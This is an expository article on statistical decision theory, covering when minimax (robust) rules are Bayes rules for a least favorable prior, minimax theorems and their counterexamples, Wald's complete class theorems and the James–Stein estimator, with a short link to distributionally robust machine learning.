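# Least favorable distributions and when robust learning coincides with Bayes-optimal learning

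## What it means for a robust rule to be a Bayes rule

In statistical decision theory, a minimax rule is a way of making decisions that minimizes the largest expected loss across all the situations its user wants protection against. In machine learning and engineering, such a rule is more often called robust. A Bayes rule instead minimizes the expected loss averaged over a probability distribution on those situations. The definition of a minimax rule doesn't involve such a distribution, but under fairly broad conditions a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule for a particular distribution, which statisticians call least favorable.

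The idea comes from game theory. Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, interpreted the statistician's problem as a two-person game of the kind John von Neumann had studied, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician plays against a fictitious opponent, called nature in the literature, that stands for whatever determines the true situation. The theory does not require anyone to actually be trying to make the statistician lose.

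### The decision problem

In one of Wald's examples, a buyer receives a lot of manufactured units, an unknown proportion of which are defective. The buyer prefers to accept the lot if that proportion is below some threshold and reject it otherwise, but inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer must decide from a random sample. The unknown proportion is the *state*, and the sample is the *data*. A *decision rule* specifies in advance what to do for each possible sample, such as rejecting the lot if more than two units in fifty are defective. A *loss* function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, measuring how bad the action is when that state is the true one.

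The loss from following a rule depends on the sample, so it varies by chance even when the state is fixed. The *risk* of a rule δ, written R(θ, δ), is its expected loss when the true state is θ. A rule has one risk for each state, and most pairs of sensible rules are hard to compare because each has lower risk in some states. To rank them, one has to reduce each rule's risks to a single number.

One way is to average the risks over the states. A *prior* π is a probability distribution over the states, whatever the reason for adopting it, and the average risk r(π, δ) weights each R(θ, δ) by the probability that π gives to θ. A *Bayes rule* for π minimizes this average. (It is distinct from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities on data, which is the usual tool for computing a Bayes rule.) The other way is to consider only the largest risk. A *minimax rule* makes the largest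 risk as small as possible.

A rule may also choose its action at random, with set probabilities, and is then called a *randomized rule*. *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) defines a rule as a map from each possible observation to a probability distribution over actions. An ordinary rule is the special case that puts all the probability on one action for each observation.

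A problem with two states, two actions and no data is enough to show how these ideas are related. With no data, a rule is either a single action or the probabilities of choosing each of the two actions.

| Rule | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 | Largest risk | Average risk under (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Action B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

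Without randomizing, the user can guarantee a risk of at most 3 by taking action B. Now suppose the user takes A with probability p and B otherwise. The risk is 3(1 − p) in state 1 and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p in state 2. Raising p lowers the risk in state 1 and raises the risk in state 2, and both equal 2 at p = 1/3. Any other p gives a larger maximum risk, so p = 1/3 is the minimax rule.

Randomizing lowers the guaranteed expected loss from 3 to 2, but the user still ends up taking A or B, and B still has a loss of 3 in state 1. The guarantee applies to the expected loss before the chance device is run, and it holds only if the state does not depend on the device's result. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) explicitly assumes that nature's choice of state does not depend on the action taken. An opponent who could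 see the result before picking the state would make the user's loss at least 3.

### Two orders of play

The minimax criterion uses the largest risk over states and the Bayes criterion uses the average risk under a prior, but both can be stated in terms of priors. For a fixed rule, the largest average risk over all priors equals the largest risk over states, because an average cannot exceed its largest term and one prior puts all its weight on the worst state. Under both criteria, then, the statistician chooses a rule and nature chooses a prior. They differ only in the order of play, with the statistician choosing first under the minimax criterion and nature choosing first under the Bayes criterion.

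- Upper value (minimax value) = min over δ of max over π of r(π, δ)
- Lower value (maximin value) = max over π of min over δ of r(π, δ)

In the upper value the statistician commits to a rule and nature replies to it. In the lower value nature commits to a prior, and the statistician replies knowing what it is. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the upper value is never smaller than the lower. The proof takes two lines. For any particular rule δ′ and prior π′,

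min over δ of r(π′, δ) ≤ r(π′, δ′) ≤ max over π of r(π, δ′).

The left end does not depend on δ′ and the right end does not depend on π′, so the inequality still holds after choosing π′ to make the left end as large as possible and δ′ to make the right end as small as possible. (In infinite problems, where a maximum or minimum may not exist, suprema and infima take their place.)

The difference between the two values is the *duality gap*. When it is zero, the order of play does not affect the expected loss.

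In the example, if state 1 has probability q, action A loses 4(1 − q) on average and action B loses 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. The better action is B when q is below 1/2 and A when q is above 1/2, and in both cases its average loss is less than 2. At q = 1/2 both actions lose 2 on average, and no rule does better. The prior (1/2, 1/2) is therefore the *least favorable prior*, the prior under which the best rule's average risk is highest. The lower and upper values are both 2, so the gap between them is zero.

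If the user had to pick A or B outright, the gap between the two values would not be zero. The upper value would return to 3, while the lower value would stay at 2 because someone who knows the prior never needs to randomize. Duanmu and colleagues recall the general result that, with finitely many states, the two values always agree if randomized rules are available. Problems with infinitely many states need further conditions.

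Game theory has separate names for the solutions of games with and without a fixed order of moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) defines it, a leader picks the best strategy in view of how a follower will reply. In a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a *saddle point*: a rule δ₀ and a prior π₀, each a best response to the other, so that

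r(π, δ₀) ≤ r(π₀, δ₀) ≤ r(π₀, δ) for every prior π and every rule δ.

The mixed rule that takes A with probability 1/3 forms such a pair with the prior (1/2, 1/2). Its expected loss is 2 under any prior, so changing the prior cannot raise it. Under the even prior, every rule has expected loss 2, so the statistician cannot do better by switching rules.

Grünwald and Dawid prove that the rule in a saddle point is minimax and is also a Bayes rule for the distribution it is paired with. Vangala (2025), in *Bayesimax Theory*, gives a short argument that covers every minimax rule, not only one in a given saddle point. Suppose the gap is zero, call the common value V, and suppose a least favorable prior exists. A minimax rule has risk at most V in every state, so its average risk under the least favorable prior is also at most V. Since V is the lowest average risk any rule can achieve under that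 prior, the minimax rule achieves it and is a Bayes rule for that prior.

### Worst cases, and Bayes rules that are not robust

The least favorable prior depends on the whole problem, including its states, losses and available rules, whereas a worst case is the state in which one particular rule loses most. In the example, the worst case for action A is state 2, and the worst case for action B is state 1, where B loses 3. Yet certainty of state 1 is the easiest prior in the problem, because a user who knew that state 1 was true would take A and lose nothing. Certainty of state 2 is not much harder, since B then loses only 1. The prior (1/2, 1/2) is hard because no single action does well under it.

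A prior that is worst for the minimax rule need not be least favorable. In this example, the minimax rule has risk 2 in both states, so every prior is a worst case for it, including certainty of state 1, which is not least favorable. Computing the worst case for a robust rule therefore may not give the distribution that justifies the rule.

Being a Bayes rule for the least favorable prior is necessary for being minimax (given a zero gap) but not sufficient. Under the even prior, which is least favorable here, A, B and every mixture of them have an average risk of 2, and all are Bayes rules. But a statistician who chooses A can face a loss of 4, and only the one-third mixture keeps the risk down to 2 in both states.

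Grünwald and Dawid give an example of the same difficulty in guessing a binary outcome, where a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The least favorable distribution is a fair coin. Every guessing rule does equally well against it, but only guessing at even odds is minimax, so finding the distribution is, in their words, "of no help whatsoever" in finding the rule. They compare this with a forecaster who states a probability and is penalized by squared error, known as the Brier score. The least favorable distribution is again a fair coin, but a forecast of one half is now the only Bayes response to it, so it must be the robust rule.

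The trouble therefore comes from ties, which many practical problems do not have. In *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026) estimate the mean of a normal distribution under squared error loss when the mean is known to lie in a fixed interval. In this setting, each prior has essentially one Bayes estimator. They search numerically for a prior that comes close to being least favorable and use its Bayes estimator. In their simulations, the worst-case risk of this estimator is between 6 and almost 18 percent below that of the best linear estimator. The least favorable prior serves here as a computational device and need not represent anyone's beliefs about the mean.

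### The same game in machine learning

Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on a sample of data, which amounts to trusting one distribution. Distributionally robust learning considers a set of distributions, the *ambiguity set*, for example all those within some distance of the training data, and picks the model with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In Wald's game, nature chose a state or a prior over states. Here it chooses the distribution of the data directly, so the counterpart of the least favorable prior is a *least favorable distribution*. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation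 in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the name by showing that if a saddle point exists, the robust model also minimizes expected loss under that one distribution. They also caution that, as in the two-state example, nature's equilibrium choice is always a best response to the robust model, but a best response need not be an equilibrium choice.

### Whose prior is it?

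In the two-state problem, the prior (1/2, 1/2) came from the losses, not from anyone's opinion about how likely the states are. This is clearer if we keep the same losses but let the user see a signal that names the true state with probability 3/4. Following the signal (A if it names state 1, B if it names state 2) has risk 3/4 in state 1 and 7/4 in state 2. The minimax rule now follows the signal with probability 2/3 and takes B regardless with probability 1/3, for a risk of 3/2 in both states. The least favorable prior is now (1/4, 3/4), but a person's actual opinion about the state would hardly change just because they were going to see a signal.

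Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, draw the general conclusion that a least favorable prior "is not an exogenous object". It depends on the optimality criterion and the available rules, and updating it on the data need not yield the user's actual beliefs. Vangala is more willing to attribute the prior to someone. In a special class of games where a Bayesian does best by reporting their own prior, Vangala treats the report that minimax theory selects as "the implicit prior of minimax agents".

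If a robust rule is the Bayes rule for some prior, has its user chosen that prior? The user chose which states or distributions to guard against, how to measure loss, and which rules to consider. The least favorable prior, if one exists, follows from those choices.

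## Minimax theorems and the cases they leave out, from 1928

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play does not affect the expected loss in a finite game. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) states his result for two players who each choose a probability distribution over a finite list of actions. If the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed, the game has a saddle point, so its upper and lower values are equal.

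Émile Borel had posed the problem. According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann's proof was rather involved, and Borel's student Jean Ville found an elementary one in 1938. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based the proof in their 1944 book on a reformulation of Ville's result. Owhadi and Scovel (2018) point out in *Towards Machine Wald* that Wald cited both the 1928 paper and the book when he brought the minimax idea into statistics. But the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states, as there often are in statistical problems.

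### A proof by separation

The proof for a decision problem with n states and finite risks represents each rule δ by a point whose coordinates are its risks in the n states. Randomizing between two rules produces every point on the line segment between their points, so the set S of all such points is convex. Let V be the upper value, and let Q be the set of points whose coordinates are all below V. Q is also convex, and it does not intersect S, because a rule with a point in Q would have a largest risk below V.

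Two disjoint convex sets in a finite-dimensional space always have a hyperplane between them. In symbols, there is a nonzero vector p such that

p · x ≤ p · s for every x in Q and every s in S.

No coordinate of p can be negative, because Q contains points with arbitrarily large negative entries in any coordinate, and a negative weight there would make p · x arbitrarily large. Dividing p by the sum of its coordinates therefore turns it into a prior. As x approaches the corner (V, …, V), the left side approaches V. The right side is the average risk of a rule under p, so every rule has an average risk of at least V, and the lower value is at least V. It cannot exceed the upper value, which is V, so the two are equal and p is a least favorable prior.

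In the two-state problem of the previous section, action A is the point (0, 4) and action B is (3, 1). The corner of Q is at (2, 2), on the segment between them. The separating line x + y = 4 weights the two coordinates equally, so the least favorable prior is (1/2, 1/2). When the user also sees the signal, the boundary of S near the new corner (3/2, 3/2) runs from (3/4, 7/4) to (3, 1). The line through those points has weights (1/4, 3/4), which are the new least favorable prior.

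With finitely many actions, linear programming gives the same result. The user minimizes v subject to every risk being at most v, and nature maximizes v subject to every action's average loss being at least v. These programs are duals of each other and have equal optimal values. *On equivalent results in minimax theory* (2004) derives the later minimax theorems of Wald, Ville, Kneser and others from the 1928 theorem, in a chain of equivalent results that includes the separation of convex sets.

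### Sion's conditions

Sion's theorem covers a much larger class of games. One player chooses μ from a set M to make f(μ, ν) large, and the other chooses ν from a set N to make it small. The theorem assumes that:

- M and N are convex, and at least one of them is compact;
- for each ν, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in μ;
- for each μ, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in ν.

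Then sup inf f = inf sup f. A compact set is, roughly, one in which no sequence can escape to infinity or converge to a point outside the set. Quasi-concavity in μ means that the set of μ with f(μ, ν) ≥ c is convex for every c, and quasi-convexity in ν means the same for the set of ν with f(μ, ν) ≤ c. Linear functions satisfy both. An upper semicontinuous function can jump up at a limit point but not down, and a lower semicontinuous function can do the reverse.

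The proof uses each assumption for a different purpose and is easiest to follow when both sets are compact. Suppose some number c lay strictly between the two values. Every μ would then have a reply ν with f below c, and every ν a reply μ with f above c. By semicontinuity, a reply that keeps f on one side of c at one point also does so at all nearby points, so by compactness finitely many replies on each side cover every point. From these finite lists, Sion constructs a mixture μ₀ of the listed μ at which f is below c for every listed ν, and a mixture ν₀ of the listed ν at which f is above c for every listed μ. Quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity extend these bounds to all mixtures of the listed points, so f(μ₀, ν₀) would have to be both below and above c, which is a contradiction.

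Sion also gives an example to show that semicontinuity cannot simply go. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and f is 0 if μ < 1/2 and ν = 0, or if μ ≥ 1/2 and ν = 1. Otherwise f is 1. A minimizer who knows μ can always get 0, and one who has to commit first can't prevent 1. The sets are convex and compact and f is quasi-concave and quasi-convex, but f(μ, 1) drops from 1 to 0 as μ reaches 1/2. (If both players could randomize, each mixing 0 and 1 equally, the two values would meet at 1/2.)

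When the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, a theorem of Kneser and Fan requires compactness and semicontinuity for only one player, and no continuity for the other.

### What the conditions require of a decision problem

Convexity and linearity are easy to establish on nature's side, because a mixture of two priors is a prior and average risk is linear in the prior by definition. Randomized rules provide both properties on the statistician's side in the same way. A convex loss such as squared error can make randomization unnecessary, since replacing a random choice between two estimates with their average never raises the loss. A user who must pick a single model from a nonconvex family, as in much of machine learning, can't randomize, and the average of two models may fall outside the family.

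Compactness is the usual difficulty. The priors on a closed, bounded interval form a compact set, but the priors on the entire real line do not. For example, take a sequence of priors in which the first puts all its probability on 1, the second on 2, the third on 3 and so on. This sequence has no limit, because the probability eventually moves past every number.

Some applied problems meet all the conditions. *Robust multi-hypothesis quantum-state discrimination under unknown common unitary perturbations* (Fujiki and Tanaka, 2026) considers an observer who must identify which of several quantum states arrived, when the same unknown disturbance has acted on all the candidates. The possible measurements form a compact convex set and the error probability is linear in the measurement, so Sion's theorem applies both to a finite grid of disturbances and to a compact continuous range of them.

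### Three separate claims

The two values can be equal even when there is no minimax rule or no least favorable prior. If a problem has a single state and actions that lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, both values are 0, but no action achieves 0, so there is no minimax rule. If a problem instead has a single action that loses 1 − 1/n in state n, for every positive integer n, both values are 1, but every prior gives an average loss below 1, so there is no least favorable prior. Estimating a normal mean with no bounds on it also has no least favorable prior, and statisticians work with a sequence of priors instead.

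When the values are equal and a least favorable prior π\* does exist, every minimax rule δ\* is a Bayes rule for it, by the argument in the introduction. In symbols:

V = inf over δ of r(π\*, δ) ≤ r(π\*, δ\*) ≤ sup over θ of R(θ, δ\*) = V.

No other prior can give δ\* an average above V, so the pair is also a saddle point. In a problem with finitely many states, π\* gives positive probability only to states where the risk of δ\* equals V, since any weight on a state with lower risk would bring the average below V. Fujiki and Tanaka use this property to identify the disturbances that limit how well any measurement can do, which are the ones that receive weight.

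The converse needs an extra condition. A Bayes rule for π\* is minimax if its largest risk equals its average risk under π\*, which rules out action A in the two-state problem. The same condition works for any prior π, without a minimax theorem. Suppose the largest risk of a Bayes rule for π equals its average risk under π. That number is at most the lower value, because it is the best average risk under one particular prior, and at least the upper value, because it is the largest risk of one particular rule. The two values must then be equal, so π is least favorable and the rule is minimax.

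### A game with no saddle point

Duanmu and colleagues take a counterexample from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook. Without any data, the user and nature each name a number from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and the smaller number wins. The user's loss is 1 if nature's number is smaller, −1 if the user's is smaller, and 0 if they are equal.

If the user commits first to any randomized rule, then for any small ε, some finite set of numbers carries more than 1 − ε of the rule's probability. Nature can pick a number smaller than all of them, which makes the user's expected loss more than 1 − 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, every rule has a worst-case risk of 1, and the upper value is also 1. If nature commits first to any prior, some finite set likewise carries more than 1 − ε of the prior's probability. The user can pick a number smaller than all of those, which makes the expected loss less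 than −1 + 2ε, so the lower value is −1.

The gap is 2, the largest these losses permit, and there is no saddle point, because a saddle point would make the two values equal. Least favorable priors and minimax rules still exist, but only trivially. Every prior is least favorable because the best average risk is −1 under all of them, and every rule is minimax because each has a largest risk of 1.

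Any ordinary probability distribution on an infinite list puts nearly all its weight on a finite part of the list, and whoever moves second can go past that part. Wald had found this problem by 1945. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) presents a version of his game in which the players name whole numbers and the larger number wins, with ties going to the first player.

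### Closing or bounding the set of states

The numbers in Ferguson's game approach 0 but do not include it. If nature alone may also name 0, the set of states becomes compact, and Duanmu and colleagues' version of Sion's theorem applies. Under that theorem, if the set of states is compact, the upper value is finite and every rule's risk is upper semicontinuous in the state, then the upper and lower values are equal and a least favorable prior exists. Here that prior puts all its probability on 0, which beats every number the user can name, and both values are 1. If only the user may name 0, both values are −1, and if both players may, both values are 0. Adding the limit point therefore produces a saddle point, but its value depends on who may name it.

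In estimation problems, researchers more commonly restrict the set of states, as Montiel Olea and Zubova did by confining a normal mean to a fixed interval. The least favorable prior is then an ordinary probability distribution and needs no special interpretation. However, the guarantee holds only if the true mean lies in the interval, and the prior may change when the endpoints change.

Duanmu and colleagues also have a theorem for sets of states that are not compact. It requires that finitely many balls of any given size can cover the set, and that the risk of every rule changes no faster than some common rate as the state varies. The two values are then equal, and the Bayes risks of some sequence of priors, each on finitely many states, approach that common value. Ferguson's game fails the second condition because neighboring numbers get closer and closer together while the loss still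 jumps by 1 between them.

### Finitely additive priors

Another repair keeps the states but allows finitely additive priors. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. A finitely additive probability has to satisfy this only for finitely many events. It can give probability 0 to each number 1/n and probability 1 to the set of numbers below any given 1/n. Under such a prior, any ordinary rule in Ferguson's game has an expected loss of 1, so the lower value rises to equal the upper value.

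Heath and Sudderth (1972), in *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory*, derived a general minimax theorem from a result about consistent betting odds. In Duanmu and colleagues' version, if every rule's risk is bounded, then the game's upper and lower values are equal, a least favorable finitely additive prior exists, and every minimax rule is Bayes for it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, also let the user randomize with finitely additive probabilities. Assuming only that the loss is bounded below, they prove that a minimax rule and a least favorable prior exist, and that every minimax rule is Bayes for that prior.

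The two theorems give Ferguson's game different values. If the user may also choose a distribution that lies below every 1/n, the expected loss depends on the order of averaging. For any fixed number from nature, the user's number is smaller with probability 1, so averaging over the user's choice first gives a loss of −1. Averaging over nature's choice first gives 1. Schervish and colleagues always average over the user's randomization before the prior, which makes both values −1, whereas Heath and Sudderth's theorem makes both 1. *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that the player whose choice is averaged first, in the "inside integral", has the advantage. It proposes weighted combinations of the two orders so that symmetric games can have fair solutions. Flesch and colleagues instead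 treat the expected payoff as a range, in which a pessimistic player uses the worst value and an optimistic player the best.

These priors are also harder to use as beliefs. Schervish and colleagues compute no posterior distributions, so their Bayes rules minimize average risk but need not come from updating on data. Their theorem guarantees a Bayes rule for the least favorable prior but not for every prior, and they construct a prior under which rules come arbitrarily close to an average risk of 0 but none reaches it. In Ferguson's game with ordinary rules, every rule has an average loss of 1 under the least favorable prior, so every rule is Bayes and the prior gives no basis for choosing among them.

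### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and colleagues prove the most general theorem using nonstandard analysis, which extends the real numbers with infinite whole numbers and infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Their priors may give infinitesimal probability to some states and may put weight on states that exist only in the extended system. If nature can choose such priors, the upper and lower values agree in every decision problem, without assuming compactness, continuity or boundedness, and some prior attains the common value. If that value is finite, every minimax rule has an average risk under that prior within an infinitesimal of the lowest that any ordinary rule achieves.

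The proof starts from the separating hyperplane. For any finite set of rules and any number v below the upper value, separation yields an ordinary prior, on finitely many states, under which every rule in the set has an average risk above v. In Ferguson's game no single ordinary prior does this for all rules, because for each prior some rule does better. But by saturation, a general principle of nonstandard analysis, if every finite collection of such conditions can be met, then one object in the extended system meets them all, and that object is the least favorable prior.

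In Ferguson's game, this prior can put all its probability on 1/K, where K is an infinite whole number. Every ordinary rule has a loss of 1 against it. Keeping only the probabilities it gives to sets of ordinary numbers produces a finitely additive prior of the kind just described. Duanmu and colleagues derive Heath and Sudderth's theorem this way. When the states form a compact set, a similar step gives an ordinary prior.

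Under the theorem, only nature can use the new numbers. Every minimax rule in Ferguson's game is then Bayes, up to an infinitesimal, for a prior that is certain of a state missing from the original list. If the user could use the new numbers too, the gap of 2 would return, because the user could answer 1/K with 1/(K + 1) and the original argument would hold unchanged in the extended system.

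## Wald's complete class theorems, from 1939

Before Wald's work, statisticians had separate theories for testing hypotheses and for estimating unknown quantities, and almost all of these theories assumed a fixed amount of data. In 1939, Wald published a common approach to both problems. Schneeweiss notes in *Abraham Wald* (2005) that the article already contained loss and risk functions, Bayes and minimax rules, and admissibility, though not always under those names. Wald recognized the connection with game theory in 1945, and in papers of 1947 and 1949 he extended the theory to experiments with any number of stages, each consisting of one observation. His 1950 book dropped the limit of one observation per stage, which made the design of the experiment part of the decision problem.

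Wald did not think that statisticians should generally start from a prior. He wrote in the book that in many problems one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discussed Bayes rules mainly because they appear in his basic theorems. He studied minimax rules because they seemed a generally reasonable choice when no prior is available, and because their theory helped him prove those same theorems. He conceded that nature can hardly be said to want to maximize the risk, but he thought that even readers who refused to act as if it did would need the theory of games for its results on admissible rules.

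### Admissible rules and complete classes

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A class of rules is *complete* if every rule outside the class is dominated by some rule inside it, so a user can replace any rule outside the class with one inside it without raising the risk in any state. A *minimal complete class* is a complete class that contains no smaller complete class.

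Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, since no other rule dominates them. If a complete class also contains a dominated rule, some other member dominates that rule, so the class would still be complete without it and is not minimal. A minimal complete class, if there is one, therefore consists of exactly the admissible rules. The earlier one-state problem with losses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no minimal complete class, because each action is worse than the next and none is admissible.

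Wald credited the idea of a complete class, and the first result about one, to Erich Lehmann, who had worked on tests of a single parameter. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) then proved a much more general theorem. Under fairly weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is at least as low in every state.

An example from the lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* has two states. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The user sees one ball and must name the urn it came from. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. There are eight rules without randomization, one for each set of colors after which the user names urn 1. Four of them are admissible:

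| Colors after which the user names urn 1 | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Bayes if the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | at most 6/41 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 6/41 to 6/11 |
| Green, blue | 1 | 3.6 | 6/11 to 12/17 |
| All | 0 | 6 | at least 12/17 |

The colors enter in order of their likelihood ratios, meaning how many times as common each color is in urn 1 as in urn 2. Rules that break this order are dominated. For instance, naming urn 1 after red or green has risks of 2 and 3.6, while naming it after blue or green lowers the first risk to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Wald's book generalizes this example. If the data come from one of two known distributions and the number of observations is fixed, the tests that compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold form a complete class.

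### Admissible rules are Bayes when there are finitely many states

Each rule in the urn problem corresponds to a point, with its risk under urn 1 on the horizontal axis and its risk under urn 2 on the vertical axis. With randomization, the risk set is a polygon. Its lower-left edge runs from (10, 0) through (3, 1.2) and (1, 3.6) to (0, 6), and the points on this edge are the admissible rules. Through any point on the edge, one can draw a straight line with no part of the polygon below it. The slope of that line gives a prior for which the rule is Bayes.

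The proof for n states changes one step in the separation argument for the minimax theorem. That argument separated the risk set S from the set of points whose coordinates are all below the upper value V. Let δ₀ be an admissible rule with risk point s₀, and replace the second set with Q, the set of points that are below s₀ in every coordinate. No rule has its risk point in Q, because such a rule would dominate δ₀. Separating the two convex sets as before gives a prior p with p · x ≤ p · s for every x in Q and every s in S. Letting x approach s₀ gives p · s₀ ≤ p · s for every s in S. No rule has a lower average risk under p than δ₀, so δ₀ is a Bayes rule for p.

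If the minimax rule has equal risks, it is the case where s₀ lies on the diagonal. In the urn problem, the minimax rule uses the second of the table's two middle rules with probability 9/22 and the first otherwise, and its risk is 24/11 under either urn. The edge between those two rules corresponds to a prior probability of 6/11 for urn 1, which is the least favorable prior.

### Which Bayes rules are admissible

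The converse, that every Bayes rule is admissible, holds only under a condition. Suppose the user in the urn problem could also give a third answer, with a loss of 0 if the ball came from urn 1 and 7 if it came from urn 2. Always giving that answer is a Bayes rule for someone certain that the ball came from urn 1. But always naming urn 1 has risks of 0 and 6, so it dominates always giving the third answer.

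A Bayes rule cannot be dominated if there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them positive probability. Suppose δ is Bayes for such a prior and δ′ dominates it. The risk of δ′ is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one, so its average risk under the prior is lower, which contradicts the assumption that δ is Bayes. With a continuous parameter, a single state usually has probability zero, so the proof works only if δ′ has lower risk across a region with positive probability. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, gives a proof of this kind using an open set of parameter values. Such a set exists if risks vary continuously with the parameter, and the prior must give every open set positive probability.

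A Bayes rule is also admissible if it is the only Bayes rule for its prior. Any rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low under that prior, and so would be a second Bayes rule.

However, an admissible rule need not be Bayes for a prior that gives every state positive probability. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) originally said it must be, and a commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample. A forecaster states a probability of heads, and the loss is the squared error. Always stating 0 is admissible, because any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads any positive probability q does best to state q, so stating 0 is Bayes only for a prior that gives tails probability 1. The risk set here has a curved edge, and the only line touching it at the point for the forecast of 0 is parallel to an axis. If the states, samples and actions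 are all finite, as in the urn problem, the risk set has flat faces, and the line can always be tilted to give every state some weight.

### The sample mean

With infinitely many states, a rule can be admissible without being Bayes for any prior. The standard example is the sample mean X as an estimator of the mean θ of a normal distribution under squared error. In units that make the variance of X equal to 1, X has risk 1 for every θ.

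For any prior, let m(x) be the density of X after averaging over θ. Differentiating the normal density under the integral sign gives

E[θ | X = x] = x + m′(x)/m(x).

Under squared error, the Bayes estimate is this conditional mean, which equals x everywhere only if m is constant. A constant function on the whole line can't be a probability density, so X isn't a Bayes rule for any ordinary prior.

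The proof that X is nevertheless admissible uses normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ². The Bayes rule for such a prior multiplies X by τ²/(1 + τ²), and its average risk is 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). If another rule dominated X, its risk would be below 1 by at least some ε over an interval of θ, because risks are continuous in this problem. For large τ, the prior probability of that interval is about c/τ for a constant c, so the rule's average risk would be at most about 1 − εc/τ. Since 1/τ shrinks more slowly than 1/τ², this bound would be lower than the Bayes risk for large enough τ, which is impossible. Statisticians call this Blyth's method. As Berger and DasGupta observe in *Larry Brown's Contributions to Parametric Inference, Decision Theory and Foundations* (2019), anyone who studies admissibility ends up using priors as a tool, whatever their view of Bayesian statistics.

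Now suppose there are p unrelated means, each with its own observation of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The observed vector X has risk p in every state. With independent normal priors of variance τ², the Bayes risk is p − p/(1 + τ²), which approaches p as τ grows. No rule can therefore have a largest risk below p, so X is minimax. But the proof of admissibility fails when p is 3 or more, because the prior probability of a fixed region shrinks like 1/τᵖ, while the gap between p and the Bayes risk shrinks more slowly, like 1/τ².

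Charles Stein showed in 1956 that the conclusion fails as well, and in 1961 he and Willard James published an explicit rule that dominates X:

δ(X) = (1 − (p − 2)/|X|²) X.

This pulls the observations toward zero, by a larger proportion when they are jointly small. Expanding the squared error and integrating by parts gives its risk as

p − (p − 2)² E[1/|X|²],

which is below p for every θ. If all the means are zero, the risk is 2, however large p is. The improvement fades as the means move away from zero, so the largest risk still approaches p and the new rule is also minimax. The worst-case criterion therefore cannot distinguish X from a rule that beats it in every state.

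The result depends on adding up the errors. No rule can dominate the first coordinate of X as an estimate of the first mean alone, because the other observations would only add randomization to a one-dimensional problem. A user who cares about one particular mean may therefore do worse with the James–Stein rule in some states. The effect extends beyond the normal distribution and squared error. Berger and DasGupta report that Lawrence Brown found in 1966 that, apart from pathological cases, the natural estimator is admissible in one or two dimensions and inadmissible in three or more for essentially any location problem and loss function.

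### When a minimax rule is safe

A rule that dominates a minimax rule must itself be minimax, so a unique minimax rule is admissible. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that a rule is the only minimax rule when it is the unique Bayes rule for some prior and its largest risk equals its average risk under that prior. The minimax rule in the earlier problem of a normal mean confined to a bounded interval meets these conditions, but the argument does not apply to an unbounded mean because that problem has no least favorable prior.

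A least favorable prior that gives positive probability to every state (or to every open set, if risks are continuous) is also enough for admissibility. Without either condition, a minimax rule can be inadmissible even with only two states and two actions. Suppose one action loses 2 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and another loses 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Both are minimax, and both are Bayes for the least favorable prior, which puts all its probability on state 1. The first action dominates the second because it loses less in state 2, but that state has probability zero under this prior.

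### Repairing the link to priors

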